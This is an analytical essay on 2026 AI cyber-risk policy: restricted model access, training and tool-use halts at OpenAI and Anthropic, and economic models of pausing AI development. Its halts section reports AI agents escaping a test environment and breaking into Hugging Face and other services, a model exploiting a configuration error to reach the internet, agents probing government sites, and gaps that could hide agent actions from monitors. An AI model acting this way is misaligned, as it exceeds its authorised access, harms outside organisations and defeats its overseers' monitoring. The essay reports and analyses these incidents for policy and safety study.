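Anthropic's dashboard does not count installations, and Anthropic warns there that a released patch may not be in wide use. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the magazine *Infosecurity*. If "typically" means the median, that matches the pace in the example, but the finding applies to flaws that attackers are already using, which owners have the most reason to patch quickly.

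For open-source software, the reduction in severity so far therefore looks much smaller than in the example. Even if users had installed all 629 patches, 88% of the reported flaws would remain, compared with 40% after four months in the example. Harm could still fall by more than 12% if maintainers fixed the most dangerous flaws first.

### The costs of restricted access

Most defenders had to do without the best tools. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them, but only about 200 organisations were in its programme at the time. The company chose many partners whose software others depend on, so that one repair could protect many users. This approach does little for a hospital or town council that runs its own software, or for a researcher who wants to check Anthropic's claims. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing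 Update* (Schneier, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

The safeguards on other models also hinder defenders. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for vetted defenders, and Anthropic's new tiers address the same problem. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense access within days, but vetting for Red Team access may take weeks, and individual researchers can't apply for that tier.

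The companies also lose sales to everyone they turn away, and the staggered release of Astra annoyed customers enough that Sam Altman apologised. But restricted models still earn money, since Anthropic planned to charge partners once their credits ran out and OpenAI sees cyber defence as an important source of revenue. IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reports that some sceptics think calling a model too dangerous to release is a marketing strategy. It may well be good marketing, but AISI's tests are independent evidence that the jump in capability was real.

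Restricted access also gives a few companies and governments a lot of power. The first partners were mostly large American firms, and the US government now helps decide who gets the fewest restrictions. Its suspension of Mythos 5 shows that foreign defenders can't count on keeping access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work, which would help if it could admit defenders on equal terms.

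The programme also creates work for maintainers outside it, who have to deal with its findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed but minor. Outside firms judged 94% of the findings they checked to be real, but Anthropic now sends most reports without that check. This gets reports out sooner but leaves more of the sorting to maintainers, who are already short of time.

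### Leaks, rivals and revealing patches

Restricted access can fail. A group on the chat service Discord reportedly reached Mythos Preview in the spring by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. A company can close this kind of leak and monitor users in the meantime, but it could do neither if someone stole the model itself. Restricting access would then do little to make a catastrophe less likely, but software that defenders had already repaired would stay repaired.

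Rivals that release similar models more freely shorten the head start that a restriction gives defenders. In April, according to Dataconomy (2026), OpenAI planned to distribute GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted users, but more widely than Anthropic, which had limited its model to roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic acknowledges that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. A shorter head start makes it more urgent for defenders to use the time they have. Four months are worth having if defenders spend them on repairs, even if the restriction achieves nothing afterwards.

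Fixing the flaws that one model finds protects against another model only if both tend to find the same flaws. Anthropic says this overlap is growing as models improve, which makes each fix more valuable but also makes an unfixed flaw less likely to stay secret. The company has therefore decided to publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90, starting with reports it sends in January 2027. It will allow more time for software that is hard to update.

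A patch can help attackers, because they can study what changed and work out the flaw. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis, head of the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, said a patch gives them a "complete blueprint". Anyone slow to install the patch may then be in more danger than before its release. Developers can reduce this danger by making updates easy to install, and network operators can limit what an intruder can reach.

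Anthropic waits before it publishes the full technical details of a patched flaw, but it is cutting the wait from 45 days to 30. If users take three months to install half of the patches, about 79% of systems will still be vulnerable when the details are published, up from 71% with the 45-day wait. The extra risk is smaller if attackers can already work out the flaw from the patch, because the longer wait would then have protected few of those systems.

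## The halts of AI training and tool use in 2026

Vetting outside users does not help when a model does harm while its own developer is running it. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. Over the next five months, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their own work more than once.

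The effect of such a halt depends on whether it stops development, operation or both. State hazard is the danger that accumulates while AI models of a given capability are running. Step hazard is the danger of building a more capable model than any before. A developer that stops training but keeps using its current models temporarily avoids the step hazard but leaves the state hazard unchanged. To remove the state hazard, it also has to stop running the models, or at least take away the tools they could use to do harm.

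### Stopping development and stopping operation

Suppose that running today's models carries a 0.1% chance of a serious accident each week, and that training a stronger one carries a one-time 2% chance (both figures are invented). If the developer stops only the training for ten weeks, the models it is running still carry about a 1% chance of an accident over that period. When training resumes, the developer faces the same 2% risk unless it has used the time to make the training safer. If it instead stops running the models for ten weeks, it permanently avoids the 1% risk, provided it doesn't make up the lost work afterwards by running twice as many agents.

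Delaying a step can reduce the severity of an accident as well as its probability, because any accident during the delay involves a weaker model. Stopping some of the running agents can also reduce severity, if it leaves fewer agents to join in when one goes wrong.

Training and operation overlap. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and learns from its scores, so an RL run involves many agents at work. Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, usually involves no such actions. Halting either stage delays training, but halting RL also stops agents that could already do harm.

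### OpenAI's halts in July and August

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The same day, it shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case.

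That first halt mostly affected operation. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a halt to development as well, a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products continued. The largest RL run that OpenAI had planned stayed on hold until 28 August.

On 7 August, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Astra had played no part in the July attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

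### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training in a supposedly offline environment exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had been probing government websites. OpenAI later attributed it to the configuration error instead.

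This pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed RL training and "internal inference" (its own use of the models) on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The wording suggests that customers kept their access to the Astra model, which OpenAI had begun releasing earlier in September. If so, the pause removed the state hazard that arose inside the company but not the part that came from public use.

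After July, OpenAI cut most of the connections through which a model might reach the internet, keeping a few for purposes such as logging and authentication. Before the restart, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found flaws in almost all of the services it had kept connected, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The two-week pause in the summer had evidently ended with many weaknesses still in place. OpenAI says it has since fixed them, and that it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

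The tests also brought a small benefit to people who had nothing to do with OpenAI. They revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that attackers could have exploited to run their own code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that updated versions of Brotli have been released.

Since the restart, OpenAI has trained its frontier models without live internet access, giving them a stored copy of web material instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI plans to keep them offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but has not said what those safeguards would be.

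OpenAI had also planned to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still listed it as a model the company was holding back. OpenAI had already built the model, so shelving it came too late to avoid that step. Shelving it keeps the state hazard from growing with every new customer, but does not limit any use of the model inside the company.

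### Anthropic's halts

When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Thirteen days later, on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

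Anthropic had already admitted in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their normal cyber safeguards for the tests. The August halts mainly reduced state hazard, because they stopped existing models from running in the settings where they were most likely to do harm.

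Anthropic's next halt was announced on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by January. Smaller-scale research continues, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) says this will make up for some of the lost time.

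Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing a new frontier model and using it to improve the next one. The wait slows work on the next model without stopping all use of the new one, since models the company has found safe for internal use can still do security and safety research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and investor pressure. UNN also reports that Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the public release of new ones.

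| What stopped | When | Main hazard reduced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From 20 July, with work resuming in stages | State |
| OpenAI's RL training on models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Step, plus the agents in training |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | Step, plus the agents in training |
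| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier RL | Disclosed on 31 August (several weeks for the RL) | State |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Both |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in September, still held back in November | State |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November to January at the earliest | Step |

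None of these was a general stop. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune that the slowdowns were a good first step but too ad hoc. He wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. If he is right about the controls, the halts only postpone most of the step hazard.

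### Whether the July attack could have done less harm

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the July test involved about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents a week after it ended, so the shutdown on 20 July came too late to limit the attack.

A quicker shutdown would have required quicker detection. OpenAI says its monitoring at the time did not cover every run in which models used tools. Under the rules it announced in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert is of the most serious kind and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

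To estimate roughly how much harm this could prevent, suppose the harm is proportional to the total hours the participating agents spend on it. Seven hundred agents working for 48 hours make 33,600 agent-hours. If OpenAI had noticed at once and stopped them after an hour, the total would have been 700, or about 2% as much. If the test had used a tenth as many agents and the same share had taken part, the harm would have been 10% as large, even without a faster shutdown. Both changes together would have reduced it to 0.2%.

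The assumption of proportional harm is weak, however. Much of the damage from a break-in may come as soon as the first agent succeeds, or only after hours of failed attempts. If one success is enough, running fewer agents mostly makes the event less likely. If each agent had a 0.5% chance of success (again an invented figure), at least one of 1,200 independent agents would almost certainly succeed, compared with a 45% chance for 120 agents. But if one of the 120 did succeed, the harm might be just as great. The number of agents would matter more if they could share what they found.

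Taking away tools is more dependable. An agent with no route to the internet cannot break into another company, no matter how many copies are running or how late the alarm is raised. As with the flood barriers, this counts as prevention if the event is defined as a break-in, and as reducing severity if it is defined as agents acting against instructions. But every route has to be closed, and the flaws that OpenAI's testers found in the remaining services show how hard that is.

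The September incident did much less harm than the July one, as far as anyone has reported. By then, OpenAI had removed many of its connections and extended its monitoring, which fits the view that fewer tools and a faster response reduce harm. But this is weak evidence, because the September incident involved a single model that contacted a chatbot, while the July one involved hundreds of agents in a hacking test. The September model might also have stopped at the chatbot under the old rules.

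The closest thing to a proper comparison comes from a different OpenAI model that works on long tasks. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had earlier acted against its users' intentions, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of those actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity, including one in which the model tried to get into computing resources that belonged to other employees. The replay holds the event nearly fixed, as a test of severity should, but the set was small, OpenAI graded its own results, and the precaution it tested was monitoring rather than a halt.

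Nobody has measured what would have happened without the halts. OpenAI claims that its systems are now secure enough to resume, and Anthropic claims that its delay leads to higher safety standards. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, but that number does not show how many an agent or a thief could have used. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published in October.

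The evidence for the state hazard itself is better. OpenAI's review of its models' past activity has led it to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. Most of these incidents may have been trivial, but they came from models that were already running, many of which would have kept running under a halt to training alone.

### What the halts cost

The companies have only partly disclosed the costs. OpenAI says that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving an amount. It estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. Unlike a two-week pause, the monitoring uses resources for as long as the models run, but it also provides protection for all that time. The agents that tested OpenAI's defences also used a great deal of computing power.

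Anthropic has mostly described what it gave up in terms of staff moved to other work. In the summer, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security targets before its members could return to their previous work. By the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Their time is not entirely lost if they do useful safety work, but customers wait longer for what these employees would otherwise have built.

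Halting the operation of models can also delay research that would make them safer, since much of that research involves running them. OpenAI tried to limit the delay by moving safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first. Anthropic's halt to external cyber evaluations had the same drawback, because such tests are one way people learn how dangerous a model is.

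## Pausing the development of more capable AI

The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted days or weeks, and each company set its own terms. Governments could instead slow the whole industry for a year or more. Researchers have modeled how much that would change the chance of a catastrophe, but their models leave out the catastrophe's severity, which a pause could also increase or reduce.

### Four proposals

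In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, published *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which lists four tentative options.

| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
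|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on stronger models | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies could generate training data in advance, and people would keep making models cheaper to run |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | Safety research is hard to tell from other research, so companies would have to publish it |
| An age limit on models that help with AI research | At least nine months old | Auditors have to judge what counts as helping |
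| A cap on risk | 1% existential risk per company per month | Outside assessors could be wrong, or give in to pressure |

The AI Futures Project would start with the simplest options and work towards the risk cap, which it considers the best of the four if regulators can run it well. Its worked example covers the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The risk cap lowers that chance to about 40%, or roughly 1% per company per month when divided among three companies. The group concedes that this is an enormous risk to allow, and compares it with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

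The same group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. China is only four to eight months behind, but much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods, and it would have no new ones to copy during a halt. The United States could therefore pause on its own for at most about a year without losing its lead.

### How a pause changes the risk

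In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan turned this example into a mathematical model. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among three uses. At full speed, 45% serves customers, 50% goes to research on stronger models and 5% goes to safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does. Safety research builds up knowledge that also protects every later model.

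The hazard rate per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period, and Ḟ is how fast it is rising. The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, and the second is the step hazard. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which scales down both hazards, so that adding about 0.69 to S halves them.

The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the hazard rate λ over the whole period, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is lower than 12% because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.386.

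Because AI speeds up AI research, AI advances through the upper half of the capability range in just the last three of the 18 months, and those three months contain three quarters of the total hazard.

The inputs are judgments, as Gan says. The 18 months, the 75% and the 40% all come from the AI Futures Project's example. Other forecasts are lower, including the forecasting group Samotsvety's 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and the survey medians that Jones cites. Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, so Gan infers it from the 40%. If a 12-month pause achieved that reduction, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. This rate, which Gan calls the fitted productivity, is the model's least certain and most important number.

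### A pause that teaches nothing

In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe even if safety research is useless and the pause produces no knowledge. Keeping the first model in operation for another year adds 0.0282 to the cumulative hazard, but the hazard accumulated after development resumes is 0.201 lower than it would have been without the pause. The net reduction of 0.173 lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, from 75% to 70.3%.

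Computing power quadruples during a year's pause, which doubles the speed of research at any given level of capability. After the restart, the company therefore spends less time with each dangerous model before reaching the next. By Gan's equations, it covers the whole range in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the end by only about five months.

The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8. Its benefit hardly changes with the starting date, but the harm from waiting grows with the danger of the model that the company already has.

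This result also requires that the danger of building a stronger model depend on how much stronger it is, not on how quickly the company builds it. If building quickly is more dangerous, a faster restart could raise the risk, as Gan acknowledges. So I would not put much weight on the 4.72 points.

Slowing development without stopping it raises the risk if nobody learns anything in the meantime. In the same model, reserving minimum shares of computing power for other uses, which leaves 7.7% for research on stronger models, raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points. An age limit on the models used for research raises it by 16.8 points. Both rules keep dangerous models in operation for longer, and the age limit adds most of that time near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

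### Learning first, then developing

A pause has far better results if safety research works. In one of Gan's policies, the company devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same development work needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research until the period ends in month 30.

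This leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe even if safety research is only 69% as productive as the fitted value, and a 2% risk at the fitted value. Customers get nothing for two and a half years. They lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two. (The five-year figure is so much smaller because AI services are worth far more by the end.)

A regulator who trusts the fitted productivity can give up fewer services by choosing a version with 7.5 months of learning and some computing power for customers afterwards. This version loses 4.1% of five-year services and leaves a risk of 8%. If productivity is below 57% of the fitted value, no policy can satisfy both Gan's assumed monthly limit on hazard and a one-year limit on delay.

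Comparing this with the pause in which nothing is learned suggests that the length of a pause matters much less than how people use it. Some of the benefit doesn't require a delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research early on, while every stronger model still arrives on its original date. If the risk at full speed is 75%, this lowers it to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have had during the period.

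### The case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is near the end of AI development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive today, for whom waiting is also dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might cure most of what kills them. He compares building one to having risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal.

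In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97% (1 minus 40/1,400).

If safety research steadily lowers that chance, waiting may be better. Let m₀ be today's death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and r the rate at which the risk declines. Bostrom's formula implies that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

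(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk is down to | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | None | 20 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 9.4 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

Rapid safety progress keeps the wait short because the work is soon done. Slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is very high.

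Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes possible, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. After perhaps a year, they will have made the easy gains. He summarizes his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": in many of his scenarios, the best policy is to pause for a few months or years between having the system and deploying it fully, and sometimes to hurry beforehand.

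Gan tests a similar idea with a 12-month pause that moves research capacity into safety. A pause at the start of the period lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting later is clearly better only if the productivity of safety research triples by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless for later models. The best start is then month 9.2, which leaves a risk of 27% instead of 30%. Bostrom expects a sharper jump in productivity, which would favour a later start. But a finished system can do harm before its developer releases it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and if a stronger system could do the same on a larger scale, the months of study that Bostrom recommends would carry a high state hazard.

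In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole exercise because it leaves out future generations, even though Bostrom's earlier work did much to make philosophers care about them. Bostrom says openly that he has left them for later, but Häggström thinks he is still responsible for what he chooses to publish first. The omission greatly affects the answer, since Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for the sake of future people.

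Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes. Some of its cases favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk of killing everyone, but he expects most people would refuse a far smaller risk, whatever lifespan they were offered. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom does not discuss. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

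### When faster growth is safer

Pausing AI development looks safe only if the world is already safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) assumes that some dangerous technology already exists. Faster development can then lower the total risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making societies richer and therefore willing to pay more for safety. The paper finds that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

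Suppose an existing technology has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe until someone invents a remedy. If the remedy takes 40 years, the total risk is 33%. If faster growth delivers it in 20, the risk is 18%. Even if the faster growth brings a separate, one-time risk of 10%, the total is only 26%. (These numbers are invented.)

The argument against pausing is stronger when danger accumulates over time than when it comes from progress itself. In Gan's scenario, the first model carries a hazard of only about 0.2% a month, so an early pause adds little risk. Waiting would be much more dangerous in a world that already faced a serious threat from engineered viruses and where AI was the most likely source of a defence.

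### If rivals keep going

One company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three racing companies finish the period in 18 months with a 75% risk. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a risk of about 4%. If only one company slows to that pace, the other two slow only part of the way. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, so in this model the race continues.

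Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, similarly finds that some domestic rules can lower the risk for the country that adopts them while raising it for the world. A monthly risk cap and an age limit on research models both do this if the rival country races, because they slow the leader late in the period and let the rival catch up with a highly capable model of its own.

If both countries agree to pause, each needs enough time to respond to cheating by the other. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later could catch up faster. In the model, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but 5.7 months two years later. Both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring cost half as much. The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer joint pause, from 2035 to 2040.

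### How a pause could change the loss

In all these models, the probability of a catastrophe varies but the loss is fixed. Gan's catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, which either happens or doesn't. In Bostrom's basic case, as in Jones's model of extinction, everyone dies. But Bostrom adds that an AI that escaped human control might well leave some people alive. He also lets his risk figure stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a 20% risk could mean a 20% chance that everyone dies or a 40% chance that half do. If a pause would save some people in the worst case, that would then count in its favour.

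A pause could reduce the loss by giving people time to prepare. The AI Futures Project makes this argument briefly, saying it expects slower development to give society more time to react. It also favours the age limit on research models because the public would encounter each model before companies used it to build the next. Governments and companies could use the time to write emergency plans or practise shutting systems down. The group offers no evidence of how much the extra time would help, and it would help little if nobody used it to prepare.

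A pause could also leave fewer firms and public services dependent on the most dangerous models. Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adoption gives this some support, since sectors that have not adopted a technology cannot get stuck with it. But a pause in development doesn't limit adoption. In the simplest of the AI Futures Project's options, all computing power would serve customers, more than double the 45% they receive when development runs at full speed in Gan's model. People could become more dependent on AI during the pause, though on weaker models. If a routine update later switched them to stronger ones, the pause would have increased their exposure.

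The best-known argument that a pause makes things worse is compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates while development stops and allows much faster progress afterwards. The AI Futures Project calls this overhang "dry tinder", and it resembles the fuel that fire suppression leaves in a forest. Bostrom adds that algorithms may also keep improving until people can run a dangerous model on an ordinary computer, where nobody could control it.

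Under Gan's equations, a company that resumed at full speed after a 12-month pause at the start would cover the upper half of the capability range in about 2.1 months instead of 2.9. This shortens the most dangerous stretch, which is why the probability of catastrophe falls even when nothing is learned during the pause. But it also leaves people about a quarter less time to notice trouble and respond, so the faster restart could make a catastrophe less likely but more destructive. A company that learns first and then develops at its original pace avoids this. The overhang problem therefore depends on how a pause ends, and limiting the speed of the restart would help.

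Bostrom also worries that when development restarts, the world will have had no practice with weaker AI. This seems only partly right, because people would keep using existing models during the pause and get more practice with them. But they would miss practice with models of intermediate capability if the restart skipped those models or passed them in weeks.

A pause may also let a less careful developer take the lead. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen, including secret programmes, development moving to less cooperative countries and an exemption for the military. Such a developer might be more likely to cause a catastrophe and less able to contain one. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China were about to take the lead, and that a pause would slow China too by giving it less to copy. The evidence on both sides consists of estimates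 of the size of the lead and models built on them. Neither measures how careful the rival would be, and Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's.

### How much larger a loss would cancel the benefit

Without evidence on the loss, we can still ask how far it would have to rise before a pause did more harm than good. As with the floods, the limit is the old probability divided by the new one. The table applies this to the policies above, ignoring their costs:

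| Policy | Risk with the policy (75% without it) | Loss that cancels the benefit, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause that teaches nothing | 70.3% | 1.07 |
| More safety research at customers' expense, without delay | 51% | 1.5 |
| The AI Futures Project's risk cap | 40% | 1.9 |
| 12-month pause at the start, with more safety research | 15% | 5 |
| Learning first, then developing | 8% | 9 |

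A 6.7% rise in the loss would cancel the benefit of the pause in which nothing is learned, and an overhang could easily cause that. The loss would have to rise ninefold to cancel the benefit of learning first, which is impossible if the catastrophe would have killed more than a ninth of humanity without the pause. The true margin is even wider, because the 8% assumes that safety research is less productive than the fitted value. At that lower productivity, the risk at full speed would be nearly 90%, and the loss would have to rise about elevenfold.

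The margin for the weakest pause also depends on the starting risk. If the risk at full speed were 5% and the pause again removed an eighth of the hazard, the risk would fall to 4.4%, and the loss from a catastrophe would have to rise by 14% to cancel the benefit. At a starting risk of 75%, removing an eighth of the hazard reduces the risk by a smaller proportion, because the remaining hazard still makes a catastrophe likely.

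If nothing were learned during the one-year pause, but people used it to prepare and so reduced the loss by a tenth, the pause's total benefit would be about two and a half times as large as it would be without the preparation. The same reduction in the loss would add only about 1% to the benefit of the policy that leaves an 8% risk.

The drawbacks of a pause include deaths that a superintelligence might have prevented. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, a five-month delay would lead to at most 27 million such deaths, assuming the AI would have ended all deaths at once. Lowering the chance of extinction by 4.72 percentage points would save about 380 million lives in expectation, out of 8 billion people. On Gan's numbers, even a weak early pause therefore saves more lives than it loses, provided that the catastrophe would have killed everyone even without the pause, so that pausing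 can't raise the death toll.

### What a cap on monthly risk leaves out

A cap on the probability of a catastrophe doesn't reward a company for making a catastrophe less severe. Suppose one company has a 1% chance each month of an accident that would kill a billion people, and another has a 1.2% chance of an accident that would kill 100 million. The expected deaths are 10 million a month for the first company and 1.2 million for the second, but a 1% monthly cap would stop only the second. A company under such a cap would also have little reason to pay for emergency plans that helped only after an accident had begun. The British survival target for banks likewise doesn't reward a bank for making its failure less severe.

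The AI Futures Project suggests a partial remedy. In the best version of its proposal, regulators would set separate limits for several outcomes, ranging from a catastrophe to human extinction. A plan that kept a catastrophe from causing extinction would then help a company meet the strictest limit, but not the others.

Whether a measure counts as lowering the probability depends on which event the cap covers. The group mentions early thresholds, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, and late ones, such as the deaths of more than a billion people. Anything that saves lives after the AI has escaped could count under a late threshold, but not under an early one. The group still leans towards early thresholds, because governments may have lost the power to respond by the time a late one is crossed.

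A monthly cap is also a weak limit on total risk. Gan's cap allows each of three companies a risk of about 1.6% a month. If the risk stayed at that level for all 30 months, the total would be 77.2%, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The policies in the model have a much lower total because they stay far below the cap in most months. Gan suggests a risk budget for the whole period instead, which would limit the total directly but still not account for the size of the loss.
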